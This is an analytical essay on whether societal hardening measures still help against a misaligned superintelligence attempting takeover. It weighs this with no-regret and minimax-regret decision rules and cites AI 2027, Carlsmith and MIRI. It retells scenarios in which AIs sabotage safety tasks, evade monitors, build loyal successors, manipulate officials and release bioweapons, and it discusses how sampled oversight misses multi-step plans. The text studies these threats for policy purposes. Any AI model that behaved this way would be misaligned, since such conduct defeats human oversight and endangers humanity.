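# Does hardening society still help if a misaligned superintelligence tries to take over?

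## The measures, the threat and four kinds of future

Societal hardening means making a society harder to damage or quicker to recover, whoever attacks it. Typical measures are offline backups, disease surveillance, software patching and cleaner indoor air. Most are older than worries about artificial intelligence (AI). People worried about AI now recommend them too, often as "no-regret" measures, meaning roughly that they are worth doing whether or not the feared threat arrives.

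A cyberattack on a hospital system shows why the label appeals. On 26 October 2026 an attack struck the University of New Mexico's health system, which diverted ambulances, told people to stay away from its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). A ransomware gang claimed responsibility. Two days later the university announced that all its facilities were working again and that it had paid nothing (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026). Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds in *Protecting Against Ransomware* that it tries to spread to connected systems, including shared storage drives, and that attackers sometimes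 take the money without providing a working key. The software cannot reach a backup on an unplugged disk, so a hospital with such a backup can restore its files without the key.

Now suppose the attacker is an AI far more capable than any person, and it is trying to take control of the world. It is then much less obvious that the disk in the cupboard matters. If the AI could defeat every defence, the money might have been better spent on stopping anyone from building it.

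### What hardening covers

An offline backup keeps a copy of the data on storage disconnected from any network, so staff can wipe infected machines and rebuild them. Disease surveillance tests patients, sewage or air for pathogens, so health authorities learn of an outbreak while it is small. Patching replaces faulty code that an intruder could use to get in. Air cleaning uses filters, fresh air or ultraviolet light to remove or kill airborne germs before people breathe them in.

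All four measures change the world that an attacker meets, not the attacker. In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Barten writes that people can contain a dangerous AI at the source or at the point where it tries to do harm, which is where hardening applies. Prevention at source means work that stops a dangerous AI from being built or from having bad goals, such as alignment research (the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) or verified limits on development.

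Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar distinction and compare it to climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that still happens. They define adaptation to AI as reducing the expected harm while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that threatens harm, an initial harmful event follows, and that event leads to wider damage. Interventions on the first two steps modify the capability itself. Interventions on the other three steps are adaptation, which they divide into three kinds. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely by making it more difficult or costly to attempt. Defence reduces the initial harm if the use still occurs,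 and remedy limits the damage that follows from that harm.

Their examples range from spear phishing, in which a criminal sends particular employees deceptive messages to get into a company's systems, to a slow loss of control as institutions hand their decisions to AI.

| | Spear phishing | Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Keep staff names and contact details hard to find | International agreements against cyberterrorism; better detection of intruders | Limits on automation in high-stakes fields |
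| Defend | Staff training; warning tools; very few people with access to sensitive files | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing information | Human approval of major decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | False documents planted among the real ones | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation | Removing harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles; shared incident reports |

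On this scheme, patching is defence and an offline backup is remedy. Air cleaning counts as defence if the first harm is a person's infection, and surveillance is mostly remedy, since it limits an outbreak that has already begun. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is partly a matter of choice, because a real case has a huge number of causal steps, which can be divided up in several equally valid ways. None of the four measures is mainly avoidance. An example of avoidance would be screening orders for synthetic DNA, which keeps a would-be attacker from getting the materials for a pathogen.

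Other writers prefer the word "resilience". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience, alongside chapters on risk assessment, development and control. Bernardi and colleagues use the word only for a society's capacity to keep adapting.

The remedy in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, removing a harmful AI from a critical role, works only while people still have the power to remove it. This condition matters a good deal for superintelligence. The hospital's backup has a similar condition: it works because the hospital's staff still run the hospital after the attack.

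### Misalignment, superintelligence and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, though it may still do its assigned work extremely well. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks, including persuasion, hacking, military planning and scientific research. A superintelligence could have the goals its makers intended, and a misaligned AI could be too weak to do much damage.

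Takeover means that an AI, or several together, gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It need not involve killing everyone. Barten describes a deliberately simple case in which an AI kills perhaps 1% of the world's population to show its power and frightens the rest into submission. If an AI crashed a continent's power grids and then lost control of them, that would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, because people would still be in charge of the recovery.

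The most demanding of these concepts is the decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on the alignment problem, quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition, a lead in technology and otherwise that is large enough for "complete world domination". Carlsmith notes that much of the classic literature assumes something a little stronger, an AI that could take over extremely easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure. He also describes a broader condition, "global vulnerability", in which humans stay in power only through some mix of AIs not choosing to seek power and people actively restricting what AIs can do. Carlsmith finds the extreme case worryingly plausible, especially if AI capabilities rise fast, but thinks people may well be able to avoid it. The broader vulnerability looks much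 harder to avoid if AI development continues.

Whether an AI has such an advantage depends on the opposition it faces. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. In principle, the same AI could have a decisive advantage over a badly defended world but not over a well-defended one. The main dispute is whether any defence people could build would make that difference against a superintelligence.

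### Four kinds of future

The value of a hardening measure depends on what happens later, and for this purpose four kinds of future are enough.

The mildest kind of future has only ordinary hazards. Criminals lock up hospital files, viruses jump from animals to people, software fails, and AI causes no catastrophe. The New Mexico attack, as reported, could happen in this kind of future.

In the next kind of future, people misuse AI to do harm on a scale they could not otherwise manage. The usual example is a pathogen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all AI leaders name a silent, fast-spreading one as their biggest fear, though Axios calls it plausible, not likely. Axios also reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers ranked 24 AI risks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12% for AI's dangerous capabilities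 and also at 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. These are expert guesses about events without precedent, so the exact figures deserve little weight. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) explored a similar danger through ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. In its scenario, which does not require an AI with goals of its own, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire weapons like it.

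In a contested takeover future, a misaligned AI could succeed or fail at taking over, so the state of defences can change the outcome. The AI may be less than superintelligent, or it may be superintelligent but still short of robots, electricity or time.

In an overwhelming takeover future, a misaligned superintelligence succeeds whatever defences society has built. By definition, hardening cannot change who ends up in control there, but this does not establish how probable such futures are.

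Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". The first kind calls for plans to contain the AI, neutralise it and recover. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand to make regaining control possible, even if costly, for instance through hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before autonomous machines can act, or physical switches that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that bind even a superintelligence, so that defenders need not outwit it.

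The two divisions do not quite match. Gruetzemacher's "impossible" describes a world with its present defences, and better defences may change the verdict. A future is contested if a well-placed switch would have turned it around, however hopeless it looks without the switch. The overwhelming futures are those that no such investment would have rescued. Gruetzemacher's framework is preliminary and includes no test of whether the proposed investments would hold, so it remains unclear how many "impossible" cases they would make contested.

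Each future is named after the gravest danger in it. In a takeover future, a society may still face ransomware gangs and influenza for years before the takeover attempt.

### The Race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known concrete picture of a takeover comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario with two endings. In the ending called Race, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built an AI named Agent-4 by September 2027 and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 develops its own drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

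The company does get a warning. Agent-4 performs better on some safety tasks when its monitors add random noise to it, which suggests that it has been quietly sabotaging those tasks. Probes of its internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

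Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is extraordinarily useful, and within a few months it becomes a trusted adviser to most senior US officials. It lobbies, trades favours and slants its advice rather than staging a coup, because people could probably still shut it down. *AI 2027* calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

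At first, all appears to go well. During 2028 Agent-5 transforms the economy and moves into the armed forces, and by the end of the year new factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. Diseases and poverty largely disappear. Then, in mid-2030, the remaining humans become too much of an impediment to Consensus-1, so it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. It lets them infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

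For hardening, the order of events in *AI 2027* matters more than their dates. People lose control around the end of 2027, and the pathogens come two and a half years later. Air filters and disease surveillance bear directly on the pathogens, but by then the governments that would run them follow the AI's advice. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, humans voluntarily give autonomy to systems that seem aligned, so the AI gains this position without breaking in. In this account, the takeover begins as contested and becomes overwhelming.

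They do not present it as the only way things could go. They write that guessing the strategy of such systems is like trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player, and they say they explored many other branches. In a later scenario from the same team, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors that are only a month behind.

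In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the fullest case for defence against the Race scenario. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, and argues that people can still influence whether any AI becomes strong enough to eliminate them.

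## What "no-regret" means and why it depends on the futures considered

### A label from climate policy

The phrase has a longer history in climate policy than in AI policy. In the glossary of its 2001 report *Working Group III: Mitigation*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined a no-regrets policy as one that "would generate net social benefits whether or not there is climate change". Under the glossary's definition, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions qualifies if its side benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, at least equal its cost to society, not counting any benefits to the climate. For example, insulating a factory's boilers would qualify if it saved more on fuel than the insulation cost.

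These two sentences differ slightly in meaning. The general definition covers two futures, one with climate change and one without. The version for greenhouse gases depends only on the side benefits, which the factory would get even without climate change. The difference doesn't matter for the factory, because if the fuel savings already pay for the insulation, any climate benefit is extra.

The economist Stéphane Hallegatte extended the idea from cutting emissions to adapting to climate change. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) lists five ways to plan for a climate nobody can forecast: using no-regret strategies, choosing reversible options, adding safety margins, relying on "soft" measures such as long-term planning, and shortening the period that a decision commits people to. Planning is difficult because one structure may have to suit several climates. In slides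 from 2010, Hallegatte noted that designing a building for Córdoba is no harder or more expensive than designing one for Paris, then asked about a building that has to cope with both climates.

*Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) gives typical examples of no-regret measures. Fixing leaky water pipes is almost always a good investment, however the climate changes. Limiting building in flood-prone areas reduces losses from floods that already happen. In many coastal cities, today's storm surges already justify a sea wall, and sea-level rise makes the wall more valuable.

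In all these cases, climate change either adds to the benefits or leaves them unchanged. So a planner who has shown that a measure is worthwhile without climate change has usually shown that it is worthwhile with climate change too. There may still be exceptions, and the standard in Hallegatte's slides allows for them, since strategies should bring benefits without climate change and in "most" climate scenarios rather than all of them.

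RAND, an American research organisation, now uses the phrase for advanced AI. Its centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) has a page called *Planning and Preparedness*. There, RAND asks what practical safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system, and then which "no regret" investments societies could benefit from today "regardless of whether a new risk materializes". Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise measures to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes.

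The reasoning about water pipes does not automatically apply to AI. A repaired pipe still saves water in a drier climate, but a superintelligence that took control of the world could end the ordinary benefits of a backup or an air filter. Showing that a measure is worthwhile if AI stays harmless therefore does not settle whether it is worthwhile if AI becomes harmful.

There is also an older dispute about whether many such measures exist, because one might expect people to have already adopted any that pay for themselves. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* sets out the two sides. Studies of particular industries tend to find waste, and so find emissions cuts that save money overall. Models of the whole economy usually assume that it is already efficient, in which case every cut must cost something. The IPCC says that no-regrets options depend on market or institutional failures, such as poor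 information, distorted prices or inadequate regulation. It also warns that most costing studies left out some external effects and some of the cost of implementing policies.

Both points apply to hardening. A hospital that spends too little on backups does not bear all the harm if it has to close, because other hospitals must take the ambulances it turns away. That is a plausible reason for a worthwhile measure to go undone. But the cost of a backup includes the staff who maintain it and practise restoring from it, as well as the disk.

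### Three tests

People who call a measure "no-regret" may have any of three tests in mind. To define them, let V(a, s) be the net value of choosing option a if future s occurs.

The strict test requires a net gain in every future considered:

V(a, s) > V(nothing, s) for every s.

The low-regret test looks at a single future, the one in which the feared threat never arrives. Call it s₀. The measure passes if it brings a clear benefit there, or at least loses little:

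V(a, s₀) ≥ V(nothing, s₀) − a small allowance.

The Canadian climate report *Degrees of Change* distinguishes "no-regret" options, which reduce risks the present climate already poses, from "low-regret" options, which cost so little that people would hardly mind if they turned out to be unnecessary.

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options, and it comes from statistics. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, starts from the difference between the best result anyone could have had in a given future and the result of the option actually chosen:

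R(a, s) = max over b of V(b, s) − V(a, s).

The chooser finds the largest regret each option could bring in any future, then takes the option for which that figure is smallest. Savage himself preferred the word "loss". He found "regret" too charged with emotion, and thought it might wrongly suggest that the chooser always finds out about the mistake. (After some takeovers there might be nobody left to find out.)

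On this definition, a "no-regret" measure can still carry regret. Suppose a patching programme gains 3 units in every future, but the same engineers could have gained 10 in each by doing something else. The programme passes the strict test because it always gains something, but its regret on Savage's measure is 7 in every future, because that measure also counts the better option missed. The IPCC mentions a broader definition that would exclude this programme, under which a no-regrets policy must not, in hindsight, have ruled out an even better outcome, but it adds that the literature on cutting emissions has not adopted this definition.

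A small example shows how the tests can give different results. A government can buy backups for its hospitals for 2 units or do nothing. If only ordinary hazards arise, the backups save 5 units, for a net gain of 3. In an overwhelming takeover future, they save nothing, and the world loses 1,000 units either way.

| | Ordinary hazards | Overwhelming takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying backups | +3 | −1,002 |
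| Value of doing nothing | 0 | −1,000 |
| Regret of buying backups | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of doing nothing | 3 | 0 |

### What an added future changes

If the government considers only ordinary hazards, the backups pass the strict and low-regret tests, and minimax regret favours them too. Adding the takeover column might change these results.

The backups then fail the strict test, because in that column they leave the world 2 units worse off. Each added future is one more condition to meet, so adding futures can shorten the list of strict no-regret measures but never lengthen it. A measure still costs something in a future where it achieves nothing, so one such future is enough to remove it from the list, however improbable that future is and however large the gains are in others.

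The zero in the example is a strong assumption, however. If the backups had already saved more than 2 units from ordinary ransomware before the takeover attempt, they would pass the no-regret test even in a future that ends in an overwhelming takeover. A measure that recovers its cost within months is therefore much more likely to pass than one that takes twenty years.

The low-regret test leaves out futures in which a superintelligence attempts a takeover, so assumptions about those futures don't affect its result. A city can therefore justify installing hospital air filters on low-regret grounds without settling any argument about superintelligence. But passing the test doesn't show whether a measure would help against a takeover, so it doesn't justify advertising the measure as good in every future.

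Under minimax regret, the worst regret from buying backups does rise, from 0 to 2. But the worst regret from doing nothing is still 3, so the government should still buy them.

The 1,000 units have dropped out of the calculation, leaving only the price of the backups in the takeover column. In a puzzle of Savage's, a person guesses whether the odd one out among three coins is a penny or a dime. Whatever the guess, the person pays a tax of 10 if the coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The tax and the bonus don't affect regret, because no decision can change them. In the same way, a catastrophe that neither option can prevent adds nothing to the regret of either, however terrible it is.

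This is an advantage over the cruder rule of picking the option with the least bad worst outcome. Under that rule, the government would compare −1,002 with −1,000 and do nothing, no matter how much the backups would save in ordinary years. Savage rejected the rule using the example of a ladder. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and causes 10 units of injury if it is defective. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome will throw the old ladder away, however many tests indicate that it is sound.

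Hardening can fail the minimax regret test even if it saves more than it costs in the ordinary future. Suppose the backups cost c and save b in that future. Their worst regret is c, in the takeover future, where they save nothing. The worst regret of doing nothing is b − c, in the ordinary future. So the government should buy the backups if they save more than double their cost (b > 2c). A programme that costs 2 and saves 3 is worth buying if the ordinary future is the only one considered. If takeover is considered too, the programme's worst regret is 2, compared with 1 for doing nothing, so the test favours doing nothing.

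That assumes an all-or-nothing choice. Savage's own version of the rule allows the chooser to mix options, for instance by tossing a coin. In the original example, with a saving of 5, the best mixture is to buy backups with a probability of three in five, which lowers the worst expected regret to 1.2. A government could get the same result by equipping three in every five hospitals, if costs and savings are proportional to the number equipped.

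If we add a contested takeover future in which the backups determine whether people keep control, doing nothing has a regret of 998 in that future. With these stakes, minimax regret would favour the backups at any price below 500, a hundred times what they save in the ordinary future. Hardly anyone would accept that without asking how likely such a future is, but minimax regret doesn't take probability into account.

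Savage illustrated this problem with an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, someone offered the bet should toss a coin to decide whether to take it, but Savage thought betting against obsolescence was obviously a very sound investment. He considered the rule tolerable, roughly, when it keeps the worst regret small compared with what other serious options could lose in futures that are not "nearly incredible".

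Savage also describes a maker of paper napkins deciding how much to spend on checking their quality. If the maker is uncertain only about the napkins' quality, minimax regret can be useful. But he also does not know how the public will react to better or worse napkins. Once those possibilities are included, the rule, rigorously applied, "would remove him from the paper-napkin business". Savage thought that people in practice do, and must, use their own probabilities for the public's reaction and keep the minimax rule for the product. The same division seems sensible for hardening. A health authority might use minimax regret to choose between filters without knowing which virus comes next, and still have to put a rough probability on takeover.

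In the backup example, a rough probability would be enough to decide whether to buy backups. If p is the chance of the overwhelming future and 1 − p the chance of ordinary hazards, the expected gain from buying them is 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p. This is positive as long as p is below 60%, so a government could be very worried about superintelligence and still have reason to buy them.

### What an added option changes

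Minimax regret depends on the list of options as well as the list of futures. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to it for this reason, and adding one row to the backup example shows the problem.

Suppose the government could also order a brief pause in AI development. If no dangerous AI is coming, the pause wastes 2 units. If one is coming, the pause delays the takeover but does not prevent it, for a net gain of 2 units. The table gives each option's value compared with doing nothing. It leaves out the unavoidable loss of 1,000, which does not affect regret because it is the same for every option.

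| | Ordinary hazards | Overwhelming takeover | Worst regret without the pause option | Worst regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy backups | +3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Brief pause | −2 | +2 | – | 5 |

The government should buy backups if a pause isn't an option, but once it is, the government should turn the pause down and do nothing. The backups are as good as they were. However, adding the pause raises the best available result in the takeover column to +2, so every option that falls short of that has more regret there.

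Savage compares this to a customer who decides to buy duck because he learns that the butcher also has geese. Such a choice violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing other options should not change how two options rank against each other. In the lecture slides *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, Gray compares eight rules for choosing without probabilities and singles out minimax regret as violating this principle.

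Savage accepted that the objection shows minimax regret does not select the best option, but replied that nobody he knew of had claimed it did. He considered it a rule of thumb for when people cannot work out what is best.

Savage also offered another interpretation that suits disputes about AI rather well. The members of a committee want the same things but disagree about the facts. Each member estimates how much the group would lose by adopting a given option instead of the one that member thinks best. The committee then adopts the option for which the largest such loss is smallest. In the backup example, a member who expects only ordinary hazards thinks doing nothing would waste 3 units, while a member who expects an overwhelming takeover thinks the backups would waste 2. The committee therefore buys the backups, since 2 is the smaller loss. On this reading, Savage says, changing the available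 options can reasonably change the result. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

Savage himself lists the obvious defects of this rule as a way of running a committee. The number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference, so one member with an extreme view counts as much as fifty with a moderate one. Members also have a reason to exaggerate. And somebody has to decide which opinions are too absurd to count, which is the same problem as deciding which futures to consider.

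The most important option to add is prevention at the source. Suppose it costs 4 units and reliably stops the takeover. Buying backups alone then has a regret of about 1,000 in the takeover column, because the government could have averted the disaster. This is the serious form of the complaint that hardening is a distraction, and it holds only if hardening replaces prevention.

The result is different if the government can afford both prevention and backups. Where prevention succeeds, the hospitals survive to face ordinary ransomware, and the backups gain their usual 3 units. Adding backups to prevention therefore improves the outcome in both futures, so backups pass the strict test against prevention alone, although they failed it against doing nothing. Buying both is also the minimax-regret choice, with a worst regret of 4. Real prevention is far less reliable than in this example, and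 budgets are limited. But calling hardening "no-regret", or denying that it is, means little without saying what the money would otherwise have bought.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making centres on the choice of futures to analyse. The method grew out of work that Lempert and Popper began at RAND in the early 1990s. They look for actions that should meet people's goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever the future brings. The method is meant for what Hallegatte and colleagues call deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. People arguing about superintelligence disagree about all three.

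Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. Slides by Lempert (2020) describe running the analysis "backwards". Analysts start with a strategy and test it in many possible futures, which can mean thousands or millions of computer runs, according to Scientia's *Solving Long-Term Wicked Problems*. They then look for the conditions that best separate the futures where the strategy meets its goals from those where it doesn't. Those conditions become the scenarios worth discussing, and people use them to repair the plan or invent another one. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* adds a trade-off analysis to decide whether the repair is worth making. They repeat the cycle until they settle on a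 strategy.

Hallegatte and colleagues give a simple, invented example in which a government wants to control floods and irrigate farms below a forested valley. It has three plans and rates each one in four possible futures, with pluses for good performance and minuses for bad.

| | Past conditions continue | Heavier rain, more demand for timber | Less rain, same demand for timber | Less rain, more demand for new forest |
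|---|---|---|---|---|
| One medium dam, no forest management | ++++ | −− | ++ | + |
| Two smaller dams, a little forest management | +++ | + | +++ | ++ |
| One small dam, a lot of forest management | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ |

A planner who expects the past to continue builds the medium dam. Working backwards, the analysts find that this plan's one great weakness is heavier rain, which would bring erosion, silt and floods. Anyone worried about bad cases rejects the medium dam and chooses between the other two options, perhaps using rough probabilities or further expert advice.

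The earlier tests give similar results here. All three plans pass the strict test without the heavy-rain future, but the medium dam fails once that future is added. If each plus counts as one unit and each minus as minus one, the worst regrets are 4 for the medium dam, 1 for the two smaller dams and 2 for the small one, so the two smaller dams are the best choice under minimax regret. The backward search also shows why the medium dam fails, which a pass-or-fail result does not. The problem is heavy rain on a badly managed forest, and once people know this, they can look for a plan that deals with it.

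Critics object that this approach is pessimistic and lets poorly understood worst cases drive the decision. Hallegatte and colleagues largely concede the point about worst cases, but they attribute this sensitivity to deep uncertainty rather than to the method, and say it may be unavoidable. They leave it to the people involved to decide, with expert advice, which bad cases the plan must survive. The chosen strategy need not do well in every bad case, as long as everyone understands the risks that remain. This standard is more forgiving than the strict test, so a hardening programme could fail in overwhelming takeover futures and still be a reasonable choice, provided nobody claims that it covers them.

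For hospital backups, the search would vary the attacker's skill, the warning time, how often staff practise a restoration and whether people still run the hospital afterwards. The backup works only if people still run the hospital, so that condition may well separate the futures where it helps from those where it doesn't. The search would also help identify what to fix, such as who holds the keys and who can switch off the power.

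The method still requires a way to estimate how a plan would fare in each future. For floods, analysts have rainfall records and climate models, though the models can disagree widely. Hallegatte and colleagues cite two for Ghana, one predicting 20% more rain by the end of the century and the other 30% less. For a superintelligence, there is no record of people defending themselves against one. Any judgement about whether a defence would fail in that future has to rest on argument, and anyone who scores every defence at zero needs to give reasons.

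## The argument that no defence matters against superintelligence

Several writers on AI risk have given reasons for thinking that every defence would fail against a superintelligence. Together, their reasons make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence can find strategies that people cannot foresee, or cannot recognise in time.
2. An intelligent attacker picks the weakest point, so closing known gaps only moves the attack.
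3. If people use AI to build their defences, the AI may compromise them.
4. Takeover may need no attack, because people may hand over control willingly.
5. So hardening does not change the outcome.

None of these writers defends all five lines in exactly this form, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes close. It proposes a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. One alternative is to build defensive technology and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues call these noble aims that "appear insufficient in this case", because they think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against.

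### Strategies that nobody foresaw

Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, says that a strategy can be superhuman in two ways. People may be unable to think of it, so they can't block it in advance, or they may be unable to recognise it as dangerous while an AI is carrying it out, so they can't catch the AI in the act. For example, a burglar who gets in through the roof by a method the owner never imagined may still set off the motion sensor, but a bookkeeper who steals through entries that look like ordinary rounding goes unnoticed.

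Sequencing all the genetic material in a city's sewage is a hardening measure that might reveal a virus nobody had imagined, but it would not help against an AI whose plan looked like good advice.

Even when people could recognise a strategy, they might do so too late. Checking everything an AI does may cost too much, and Carlsmith notes that checking only a sample works badly if the AI needs just a few actions to succeed. For example, an overseer who checks one action in ten at random has a 59% chance of missing every step of a five-step plan (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The AI might also take all its harmful actions too quickly for anyone to respond.

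Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose to a superintelligence. The book tells a story of how this might happen, but they write in its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They think they can predict the loss without knowing how it would happen. Another page of the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they could easily predict that it would win.

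The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a similar point against Buterin in a reply to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which reposted Buterin's essay for discussion. Buterin had considered pathogens, hacking and persuasion separately and argued that none of them would make the AI's victory certain. Demski answered that whatever method a superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people could devise. On this view, showing that clean air and rapid testing would blunt the viruses in *AI 2027* proves little, because an AI facing those defences would choose something else.

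No list of blocked attacks, however long, could refute Demski's reply. The reply therefore depends heavily on the comparison with chess, where both players start with the same pieces. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that if the superintelligence starts with only its king and pawns, even an unpractised human with a full set can beat it easily. So Stockfish's skill is enough to predict the winner only if its position isn't hopeless. MIRI's *The Problem* replies that real life allows far more kinds of move than chess does, and that people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still cover only a small fraction of the possibilities. That makes an unforeseen strategy more likely to exist, but the AI would still need the means to carry it out.

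### Knights against nuclear weapons

MIRI expects a superintelligence to win because it would have better technology, just as a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. A starker comparison is medieval knights facing nuclear weapons.

The comparison is apt in some ways. The knights could not have foreseen the bomb, because it depends on facts about the atom that nobody knew until the twentieth century. They would not have recognised the attack either, since a bomber ten kilometres up would have looked like a speck in the sky. A council on hardening the castle would have discussed ladders, tunnels and catapults, and even sensible recommendations about these would not have saved the castle.

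But the comparison assumes the attacker already has a finished bomb. A modern physicist stranded alone in the 11th century would know roughly how the weapon works but couldn't build one without an enrichment plant and the electricity to run it. *AI and cheap weapons* argues that even today, a nuclear weapon would still require enrichment and large-scale manufacturing if AI made technical expertise freely available. By contrast, expertise is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, and groups without state backing can afford the laboratory and the initial pathogen.

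The knights example therefore works better for pathogens than for the weapon it names, but people already have general defences against airborne pathogens, such as air filters. A superintelligence might still find something just as cheap that no existing defence would stop. Scher and colleagues suggest advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation as possibilities.

The comparison also gives the attacker nine centuries of progress. MIRI thinks a superintelligence could make that much progress quickly. As a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so get about 200 years of thinking done every week. But MIRI accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast. A car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times faster, because there is still traffic and time spent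 in the shop.

Suppose a weapon would take human scientists ten years to develop, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for physical tests. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than humans would finish the thinking in about seven hours. The tests would still take two years, during which somebody might notice them.

MIRI answers that good planning can replace many of the tests. Engineers who build space probes can't rely on trial and error, so they plan carefully and run simulations. A superintelligence could approach every project this way. MIRI also expects it to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, because experiments on small things run faster. The main uncertainty is probably how far thought can replace experiment, which nobody has measured for a superintelligence.

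The attacker may not need a nine-century lead. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares superintelligence to the British colonisation of Australia, where a society with stronger technology and organisation seized land and devastated the Aboriginal population. The technological gap was much smaller than the one between knights and nuclear weapons. But the Aboriginal communities were also small and dispersed, so the case doesn't show what technology alone could do against eight billion people.

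People might well build factories for an AI, whereas the knights would hardly have helped their enemy build an enrichment plant. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describes enormous pressure to create a robot economy run by superintelligence, because whoever did so first would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. In *AI 2027*, people hand the attacker its industry, as in premise 4.

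### The weakest point

An intelligent attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the weakest point in the defences. Suppose an AI would have a 60% chance of taking over with a pathogen, 40% by hacking and 30% by persuasion, and can try only one. It would choose the pathogen, so making people harder to persuade would not lower the chance of a takeover.

If people close off the pathogen route, however, the AI has to fall back on hacking, and its chance of success drops from 60% to 40%. Closing a route achieves nothing only if another is just as good. Premise 2 therefore depends on premise 1, because it requires so many good strategies that removing one barely matters.

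Defenders are worse off if the AI can try several routes at once. MIRI expects a superintelligence to do this if necessary, and says only one attempt has to work. If each of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. By contrast, an attack that has to get past three independent barriers, with probability p of getting past each, succeeds with probability p³.

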